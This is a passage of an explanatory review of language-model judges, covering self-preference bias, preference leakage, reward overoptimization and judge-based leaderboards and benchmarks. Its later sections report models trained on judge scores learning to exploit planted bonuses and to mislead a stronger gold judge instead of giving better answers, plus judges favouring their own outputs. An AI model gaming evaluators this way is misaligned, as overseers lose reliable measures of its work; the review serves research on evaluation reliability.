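Excluding a judge's verdicts on its own answers solves the problem of self-preference if the judge prefers those answers because it recognises its own writing. The exclusion is not enough if the judge favours familiar wording, because it will also favour other models that write the same way. Researchers have proposed several causes, and some of their experiments test the proposed cause much more directly than others.

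### Recognising its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether a judge favours its own text because it recognises it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 2,000 news articles that also came with human-written summaries. The researchers then showed each model pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which one it had written and which was better. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary, which produced a recognition score from the first question and a self-preference score from the second.

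GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the GPT models at all.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, to see how this affected self-preference. They used 500 articles for training and 500 others for testing. Both models reached more than 90% accuracy, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. This also held when the training and test articles came from different collections.

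As controls, they fine-tuned the models on other tasks: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. These models fell on the same line. The researchers also considered whether fine-tuned models recognised and preferred their own summaries simply because they now wrote better ones. After the researchers excluded some runs that had started to produce gibberish, judges' average preference for the new summaries over the old ones was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 that would mean no preference.

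The linear relationship is suggestive, but it could have other explanations. The recognition training taught the models to reply with the number of their own summary when shown two, and they may have done the same when asked which summary was better. The control tasks can't rule this out, because none of them was designed to make the model's own summary the right answer.

Recognition and preference could also depend on the same cue. Suppose a model writes long summaries, rates long summaries highly and labels any long summary as its own. Its recognition and preference scores will then rise and fall together, even though recognition doesn't cause the preference. Panickssery and colleagues discuss a case like this and argue that length would then be the means by which the model recognises itself, so the case is no objection to their hypothesis. That argument seems too generous to the hypothesis,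 since the model would rate a long summary by another author just as highly.

The results for individual pairs are mixed too. If recognition drives each choice, a model should prefer its own summary mainly in the pairs where it recognises that summary. The rank correlation between recognition and preference rose from 0.41 to 0.74 when GPT-3.5 was trained and tested on the first collection, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2. The researchers called their evidence initial and said it could not fully validate the causal claim.

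All three models are now old, and even then their ability to recognize their own text was unreliable. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 test with short fables in which GPT-4 identified its own text less than half the time. Later work mostly turned to other explanations. One, described in the previous section, is that much of the measured preference arises because the judge's own answers are good or because the judge is uncertain.

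A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* gave another explanation, which may also apply to the medical judges in the previous section. A judge that grades an answer in effect answers the question again, usually in the same way as before, so it can favour its own answers without recognising them. This can't explain all self-preference, because Roytburg and colleagues found three large judges that favoured their own text even over text with the same wrong answer.

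### Familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the perplexity of a text $y$ with $n$ tokens, given the prompt $x$, is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right).$$

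If the model gave every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and if it gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. A low perplexity means that the model generally gave the tokens high probabilities. Models tend to have lower perplexity on their own text than on other text, since they generated it by choosing tokens to which they gave high probabilities.

The researchers first measured self-preference with users' votes from Chatbot Arena. As judge, GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 gave only the list. The user preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

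The 52-point gap probably overstates the bias. Users preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 comparisons. If they picked the worse answer 5% of the time, more than a third of the 278 votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, and a GPT-4 verdict for its own answer would be correct in those cases.

The test of familiarity used six small open models from 2023, including Vicuna-13B, and grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Nearly all the models favoured the less surprising (lower-perplexity) answer. Users did too, which makes sense because clear, relevant answers are often predictable, but four of the six models favoured it more strongly than users did. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models later showed the same tendency.

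The researchers then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. Authorship therefore seemed to have little effect beyond that of familiarity.

However, this evidence is observational. Wataoka and colleagues compared answers that already differed in perplexity, and such answers also differ in content and quality. The comparison with users deals with part of this problem. A more direct test would be to reword an answer so that the judge finds it less predictable, have people confirm that it is still as good, and see whether the score falls. The researchers also could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference of the judges in their study.

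If familiarity causes self-preference, a judge used as the reference will favour any model whose text is predictable to it, even when the judge's own output isn't being compared. Of two equally good models, the one whose wording is closer to the judge's will then win.

### Choices without a writing style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having models select story elements instead of writing stories. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles for a story. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful, and did this 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on each other, and whether the story would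 be worth telling.

The selections could still often be matched to the models that had made them. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. A judge could therefore in principle have favoured selections that reflected its own taste in stories.

At first it looked as if many did. Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than those of others, and Kimi K2.6 did so by more than a point. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores, so Kimi may simply have chosen well. To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted the model

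$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{self} + \text{judge} + \text{selector} + \text{selection},$$

where "self" is 1 if the judge is scoring its own selection and 0 otherwise. The other terms allow for a strict or lenient judge, for a model that selects well or badly, and for differences between individual selections. What remains in $\beta_S$ is self-preference.

The measure of self-preference, $\beta_S$, was 0.18 points with all ten judges, but 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. These two judges hardly distinguished between selections, and at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion fell on two neighbouring scores. Such a judge can seem to favour itself even if it doesn't. Suppose the other judges score its selections a point below average, while it gives all selections about the same score. The formula predicts that it will also score its own selections a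 point lower, and the difference is counted as self-preference.

Removing judges after seeing their scores is somewhat questionable, so the researchers also kept all ten and let the size of self-preference vary by judge. The average was then no longer statistically significant (95% interval −0.08 to 0.44), but the standard deviation between judges was 0.41 points. An average near zero is compatible with some judges favouring their own selections and others marking them down.

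Chae and colleagues take the result as evidence against familiarity, because each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. That assumption doesn't follow from Wataoka and colleagues' definition of familiarity. Every selection used the same ready-made sentences in shuffled order, and nobody measured their perplexity. A judge may find its own sentences predictable without favoring its own choice of someone else's sentences. The experiment is better evidence that self-preference, where it exists, works mainly through wording.

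### Labels that name the author

The same researchers then told the judges whose selection they were scoring. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs, matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored nearly the same. (Each model had made only 30 selections, so some must appear in more than one pair.) The judge scored each selection separately, three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with a label attributing it to "another language model", so half the labels were false.

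Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average (0.29 to 0.57, depending on the criterion). The true author made no significant difference. This is the cleanest experiment on any of the causes, because the two prompts differed only in the label.

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, although they differed in whether they raised their own selections or lowered the others. Here are six of them, with changes measured against their scores without labels:

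| Judge | Own minus others, without labels | Change when labelled as own | Change when labelled as another's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

Without labels, Grok and Qwen scored their own selections lower than those of others, but the label still raised their scores. A judge's scores without labels therefore don't predict how a label will affect its scoring.

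Earlier experiments had found label effects that were harder to interpret. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary with their own label in one of the two collections, but the swap had no clear effect in the other collection or for Llama 2. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues in which the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. Claude's apparent preference for itself and Gemini's apparent bias against itself might both just be responses to the names' reputations. The new experiment avoided this problem by using labels that named no model.

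The effect was smaller and less uniform for research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in one style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Nobody has repeated the experiment on tasks with checkable answers, where a label would be less able to change the verdict.

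For most benchmarks, the remedy is to leave the author's name out of the prompt. This is harder when a model reviews and improves its own draft, because the draft is often in the same conversation as the model's earlier work. If another model's draft is 0.3 points better, a label effect of 0.43 would still put the judge's own draft ahead.

### Shared training data

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often train smaller models on answers written by a stronger one, and may then use the stronger model to judge the smaller ones. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this bias its name and distinguishes three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same model family.

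The main experiment tested the closest relation, in which the judge also wrote the training data for one of the models it judged. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. On each set of answers, the researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen2.5 14B. They started from base versions, which had not yet learned to chat from other models' data. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged these "students" against each other on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

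The leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the win rate the other judge gives the same student. If $W(i,j)$ is student $i$'s win rate according to judge $j$, the surplus for student $i$ is

$$\frac{W(i,i) - A}{A}, \qquad A = \frac{W(i,i) + W(i,j)}{2},$$

and the leakage score is the average of the surpluses for both students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins, and Gemini gives that student only 40% and its own student 60%. Then $A$ is 50% and both surpluses are 20%, so the leakage score is 20%.

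| Judges and their students | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over the two benchmarks. A score of 27.9% would result if each judge gave its own student about 64% of the wins. A bias of that size is large enough to decide most comparisons between models of similar quality.

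Li and colleagues conclude that leakage exists in most pairs, but both large effects involve Gemini, and there is almost none between GPT-4o and Llama. The score can't show which judge is responsible. Without ties, the two students' win rates add up to 100%, so the score only measures how far the two judges disagree about one contest. Gemini might strongly favour its student while the others are neutral, or GPT-4o and Llama might share a preference that Gemini lacks. Human votes on the same answers would help distinguish these explanations.

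Leakage was strongest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suspect that these models mostly learn surface features such as format, and less of the substance. When they mixed the judge's data with human-written answers or data from other models, leakage grew with the judge's share. The main experiment is therefore close to a worst case, because all of its data came from one model.

They also report that leakage is greater when the judge is more closely related to the model that wrote the training data, that it affects subjective questions most, and that judges have difficulty recognising their students' answers. The last finding is evidence that self-preference doesn't require self-recognition. Familiar wording is a more natural explanation, since a student learns to word its answers as its teacher would.

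### A judge's character

Developers now also train models to have a particular character, which could affect their verdicts. In the LessWrong forum post *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) describes an experiment with judges trained to have different characters. The judges gave different scores to identical stories, but favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote a story were no better at recognising that model's character.

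This experiment is small, preliminary and limited to one kind of text. If the result holds, a judge's character would mostly change how strict it is. Strictness would have little effect on a ranking if the judge were equally strict with every model, but it would matter for a pass mark, because a model could fail after a developer changed only the judge's character.

### Which remedies work against which cause

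The two simplest remedies are to hide the author's name and to exclude the judge's verdicts on its own answers. Neither works against every cause:

| Cause | Hide the author's name | Exclude the judge's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship label | Removes the bias | Removes the bias |
| Recognition of its own text | No effect | Removes the bias |
| Familiar wording | No effect | Bias remains towards models that write alike |
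| Shared training data | No effect | Bias remains towards models trained on the judge's answers |

Rewriting every answer in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals, should reduce the effects of familiarity and of surface features that students copy. The judge may still find the rewritten text familiar, but about equally so for every model. However, rewriting can introduce errors and hides real differences in how well the models write. It also doesn't change the judge's opinions, so a model that shares the judge's mistaken view of a drug would still benefit.

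Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving less weight to any judge for which a particular answer is very predictable. This requires the judges' token probabilities, which they could not get for GPT-4. The weighting could also penalise an answer for being clear and conventional.

A judge unrelated to any of the models would avoid leakage, but developers rarely disclose whose answers they trained on, so a team may not be able to tell which judges are unrelated. The team can still have people grade a sample of answers from each model, then check whether the judge's scores differ from those grades more favourably for some models than for others. This would reveal favouritism whatever its cause, provided the human graders don't share it.

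## Training against one judge and scoring with a stronger one

A judge can agree well with human graders on a sample of answers and still fail when a developer trains a model on the judge's scores, because training favours the answers that the judge overrates. Underrated answers do less damage, because training makes them rarer.

### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-$n$ selection, which requires no training. A model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10. Ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 9, and the judge scores them correctly. But one answer in 100 is worthless, and the judge gives it a 10. On a random sample, this judge is right 99% of the time.

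If any of the $n$ answers is worthless, the system picks it. The chance that none of them is worthless is $0.99^n$, and the best of $n$ ordinary answers has an average quality of $9n/(n+1)$. The average true quality of the chosen answer is therefore

$$0.99^n \times \frac{9n}{n+1}.$$

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | Judge's average score | True average quality | Chosen answer is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
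| 1 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 10% |
| 100 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 100% |

Selection improves quality until $n$ is about 10 and then lowers it, while the judge's score keeps rising. If only one answer in 1,000 is worthless, quality peaks later and higher, at 8.5 when $n$ is about 31, but still drops to 3.3 at $n = 1{,}000$. A more accurate judge delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. A spot check would probably miss the problem, since a random sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing none of the worthless ones.

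*Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the same point about training: the result depends much more on how accurate the proxy is among the best answers than on its overall accuracy.

### The gold reward model

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

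They used both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before optimization and $\pi(y)$ the probability afterwards, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

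the average log ratio over the optimized model's answers. For best-of-n selection this equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

$\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. Each method has its own values of both. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and would return to zero at $d = 5$. Halving $\beta$ would double both the peak gain and the $d$ at which it occurs.

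The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, not from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

As the proxies grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so optimization against a larger proxy could go further before the gold score fell. More labels also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the large proxies did little better than chance. Making the optimized model larger mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than a smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

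Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those they had trained the proxy on. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then apply this to answers that are already far too long. Simple random noise can't explain the decline, because it would only slow the rise in quality.

The design assumes that the gold model is always right. In one published example, the models scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, so the experiment counts it as better than the sponge, though most people would probably disagree.

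The experiment therefore shows that optimizing a model against a weak evaluator can lower its score from a stronger one. It doesn't show how either score relates to what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and name the gap between the labels and human intent as a second source of overoptimization that their setup leaves out.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, to measure how much additional preference data helps. The highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth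 is slow under both. The paper's theory also implies that the amount of optimization a proxy can support, measured by KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

### AlpacaFarm: the same training with people

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) partly tested this kind of simulation. The researchers first trained LLaMA 7B to follow instructions, then ran the same further training with preferences from people and with preferences from language models. Each set of preferences compared pairs of the model's answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained a reward model on each set and then optimized the instruction-following model against it.

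The human preferences came from 16 crowdworkers. The simulated preferences came from 13 combinations of models and prompts, and the researchers reversed a quarter of them at random to imitate human inconsistency. A third set came from GPT-4 with a single prompt. In each case, the same kind of annotator also evaluated the finished models by comparing their answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

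With human annotators, the win rate rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing, so overoptimization also happens without a gold model. The 13 simulated annotators reproduced this rise and fall. When GPT-4 was the only annotator, win rates did not decline, although it agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did (65% against 66%). A developer who had used GPT-4 both to label and to evaluate would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

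The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4's verdicts were much more consistent than people's, which made it easier to train an accurate reward model on them. That is good news for a developer who wants to satisfy GPT-4. It doesn't show what happens to human opinion as training continues, because people evaluated only one version of the model trained on GPT-4's labels. Here is how often people preferred each model's answers to the older model's:

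| Source of the training labels | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| People | 55% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators, with reversed verdicts | 43% |

The last row shows that simulated evaluation can mislead. Training on the simulated annotators' labels raised the win rate from 37% to 47% when those annotators judged the outputs, but produced no improvement when people judged them. Training on GPT-4's labels did improve the win rate with human judges, by about half as much as training on human labels.

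Simulation was more reliable for comparing training methods. The ranking of the methods and some existing models under simulated training and evaluation correlated at 0.98 with the ranking under human training and evaluation. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend using the simulator to choose a method, but not to produce the final model.

The crowdworkers were an imperfect reference too. They favoured long answers, and training on their preferences made answers longer. They also preferred the best 7-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT by a small margin, probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short.

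### Does a better training judge prevent the decline?

Recent experiments replace the reward model with a language model judge, often one that applies a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as a strong one. A panel of three frontier judges then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

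At regular intervals during training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They counted how much of the credit for these, weighted by the rubric, all three panel members rejected:

| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit rejected, start of training | New credit rejected, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
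| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 39% | 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21% | 15–21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19–28% | 19–28% |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria when it graded ordinary answers, but by the end of training, most of the new credit it gave in medicine was wrong by the panel's standard. These figures are only loosely comparable because they have different denominators. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but about one-seventh as often, and its error rate did not grow.

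Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint. The researchers ran each setup only once, so the exact steps could differ in another run.

Using a better judge did not solve the second problem, a flaw in the rubric. When given the rubric, the three frontier judges preferred the medical model trained against the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

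A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. The judges without a rubric may also have been too harsh, since Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 mark down padded answers. But the trained models' answers contained more incorrect claims, so length is probably not the whole explanation. Anyone using this panel as the reference would first have to decide whether to give it the rubric, because that decision reverses the result.

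In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a changing subset of the rubric's criteria during training. This requires no extra judge calls, but it can't add penalties missing from the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write as if the rubric were in its prompt. In all four main runs, the measure closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Developers could use it to decide when to stop training, although so far the main evidence that it works is its agreement with the panel.

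### Training with a known bias

A gap between two judges' scores doesn't show which judge is wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by adding a known bias to one score. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a larger Qwen model, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as a specific word or format. The score without the bonus served as the reference. Any gap between the two scores must come from the added bias, although the reference still has any biases the larger model has.

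In six of eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478. It began sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, probably because training then reinforced the feature and good answers together. In the other two runs, the model never exploited the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

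On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the runs with a planted bias ended between 36.1 and 44.4. On Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers in pairs, some of the biased models hardly declined. One of them, trained for instruction following, scored 10.5, while its counterpart trained without the bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happened to reward the habits these models had picked up. If so, a developer who used only Arena-Hard would have missed the damage.

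### When training misleads the stronger judge too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the gold-model design to language model judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. GPT-OSS-120B was the gold judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, used those models as judges to train three other small models, and had the gold judge evaluate the results.

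Some training judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first. Nearly all the models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score from their training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. This matches what Gao and colleagues found for reward models.

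Agreement with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha on a fixed set of answers, was a poor guide to how training would turn out:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.897 | Falls |
| 4B, reasons, learned from scores only | 0.851 | Falls |
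| 4B, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Rises |
| 8B, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 0.893 | Rises |

Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to a decline, while training against a much smaller judge with lower agreement did not. The two 4B judges had almost the same agreement, but training against them led to opposite results.

In the last two rows, the models learned to mislead the gold judge instead of giving better answers. The researchers found this by reading the outputs, since scores from both the training judge and the gold judge kept rising. Rewriting the gold judge's prompt several times did not help. *MetaRubric* (2026) also reports that some judges can give high scores to outputs with no useful content.

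In this case the two curves never diverged, so comparing the training judge with a stronger one would not have revealed the problem. A third judge, GPT-4.1, also missed it. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, it preferred the answers of one of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put this small model slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5.

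The training judges may have learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that the same outputs misled both. This can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. One clue in the gold scores was that they rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, which is a good reason to read the outputs.

The trained models based on Qwen did worse on Arena-Hard than the one based on Llama, and newer judges may be harder to mislead. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy. They thought the models of the time were too weak to do this, but four years later a model with 8 billion parameters did it.

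### A check by human experts

Training on a judge's scores can also produce improvements that experts confirm. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, using a frozen copy of it as the judge. The copy was no more capable than the model it graded, but it had a rubric that another model had extracted from a published paper on the same problem. The model being trained was not given the rubric.

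Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the rubric criteria. The rubric probably explains much of this success, because it gave the judge information that the model lacked. A correct reference answer similarly helped the judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested.

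In early runs the plans grew much longer, so the researchers set a strict length limit and penalised plans that exceeded it. The experts compared plans only in machine learning, while a panel of frontier models evaluated those in medicine and other sciences. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could judge only how promising they looked.

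## Judges already used as the reference, alone and in panels

In the training experiments, a stronger judge or a group of experts checked the first judge's scores. In everyday use, one model's verdicts often go unchecked into a leaderboard, a benchmark score or a company's statistics.

### Leaderboards with one judge

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two leaderboards for chatbots, compare every model with a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions, and the first version of Arena-Hard used 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, so one of the two answers it compares is always its own.

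AlpacaEval reports each model's win rate, now usually corrected for length. Arena-Hard shows the judge each pair in both orders, asks how clear the win is, and converts the results into strengths with the Bradley-Terry model. Because every model faces only the baseline, the conversion changes little. If a model wins a share $w$ of its comparisons, its strength relative to the baseline is

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w},$$

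which is 0.41 for a win rate of 60% and 1.39 for 80%. The order by strength is the same as the order by win rate, and any set of verdicts, good or bad, produces a neat list.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) uses Arena-Hard as a case study to measure how well a judge's overall verdicts follow from its scores on the separate criteria in its rubric. A judge might, for example, prefer answer A on correctness, completeness and clarity but call B better overall, and the leaderboard would record a win for B. The paper reports that many widely used judges do not follow their rubrics faithfully, and that the final ranking hides this. An overall verdict can still be right if it rests on something the rubric omits, but then the score doesn't measure the criteria in the rubric.

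The main argument for these leaderboards is that they agree with human votes. With the length correction, AlpacaEval's ranking correlates at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's. The judge can clearly tell strong models from weak ones, but such a correlation guarantees little about the top of the list. Suppose a judge ranks 50 models, puts the best ten in exactly reverse order and places the other 40 perfectly. The squared differences in rank add up to 330, and the rank correlation is

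$$1 - \frac{6 \times 330}{50 \times (50^2 - 1)} = 0.984.$$

The gaps at the top are also small. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked at the ten best models in one version of AlpacaEval 2.0 and found a median gap of 1.09 points between adjacent models. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points, so chance alone could swap some adjacent models. Changing the judge could have a larger effect, since judges in a separate experiment described below favoured models from their own family by 6.7 points on average, more than eight of the nine gaps. Awuni and colleagues offer this only as a comparison of sizes, because they did not rerun AlpacaEval with other judges.

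When Lee and colleagues ranked six older models, the order depended on the judge. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts usually matched the order from human votes, while Gemini 3 Flash's never did.

### What people still do in expert benchmarks

Benchmarks of professional work divide the job between people and a model. Three of the best known come from OpenAI:

| Benchmark | What people do | What the model does |
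|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Physicians write the criteria and label a sample of answers | Decides whether each answer meets each criterion |
| PaperBench (reproducing machine learning papers) | The papers' authors help write the rubrics, and people grade some attempts by hand | Reads the code and results and marks each item in the rubric |
| GDPval (tasks from many occupations) | Professionals supply the tasks, and experts compare the finished work without knowing who made it | Predicts the experts' choices, as a cheaper option |

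Experts make the final judgments in GDPval's main results. In the other two benchmarks, people set the criteria for good work and a model applies them to each answer. People check the model's grading on a sample, but developers then use it to grade systems built after that sample was drawn. Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ a lot between the models it grades, so an earlier check may not hold for a new system.

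Judges can misapply even a finished criterion. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested judges on a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. In the paper's invented example, the user had already given all the details, and the answer consisted only of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed because it asked follow-up questions, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, also marked it as met but gave no explanation. A program that collects only the verdicts would give the answer full credit in both cases.

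These were small judges, and a stronger one might not make this mistake. But the prompt format also affected a panel that included larger models. Han and Kim compared the panel's majority verdicts with those of physicians using macro F1, which averages the scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common label does not dominate. The macro F1 was 0.681 with the plain guidelines and 0.619 with HealthBench's official grading prompt, even though the official prompt asks for an explanation first. They had not planned to compare the prompts, so the comparison needs repeating.

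### A developer's measurement of itself

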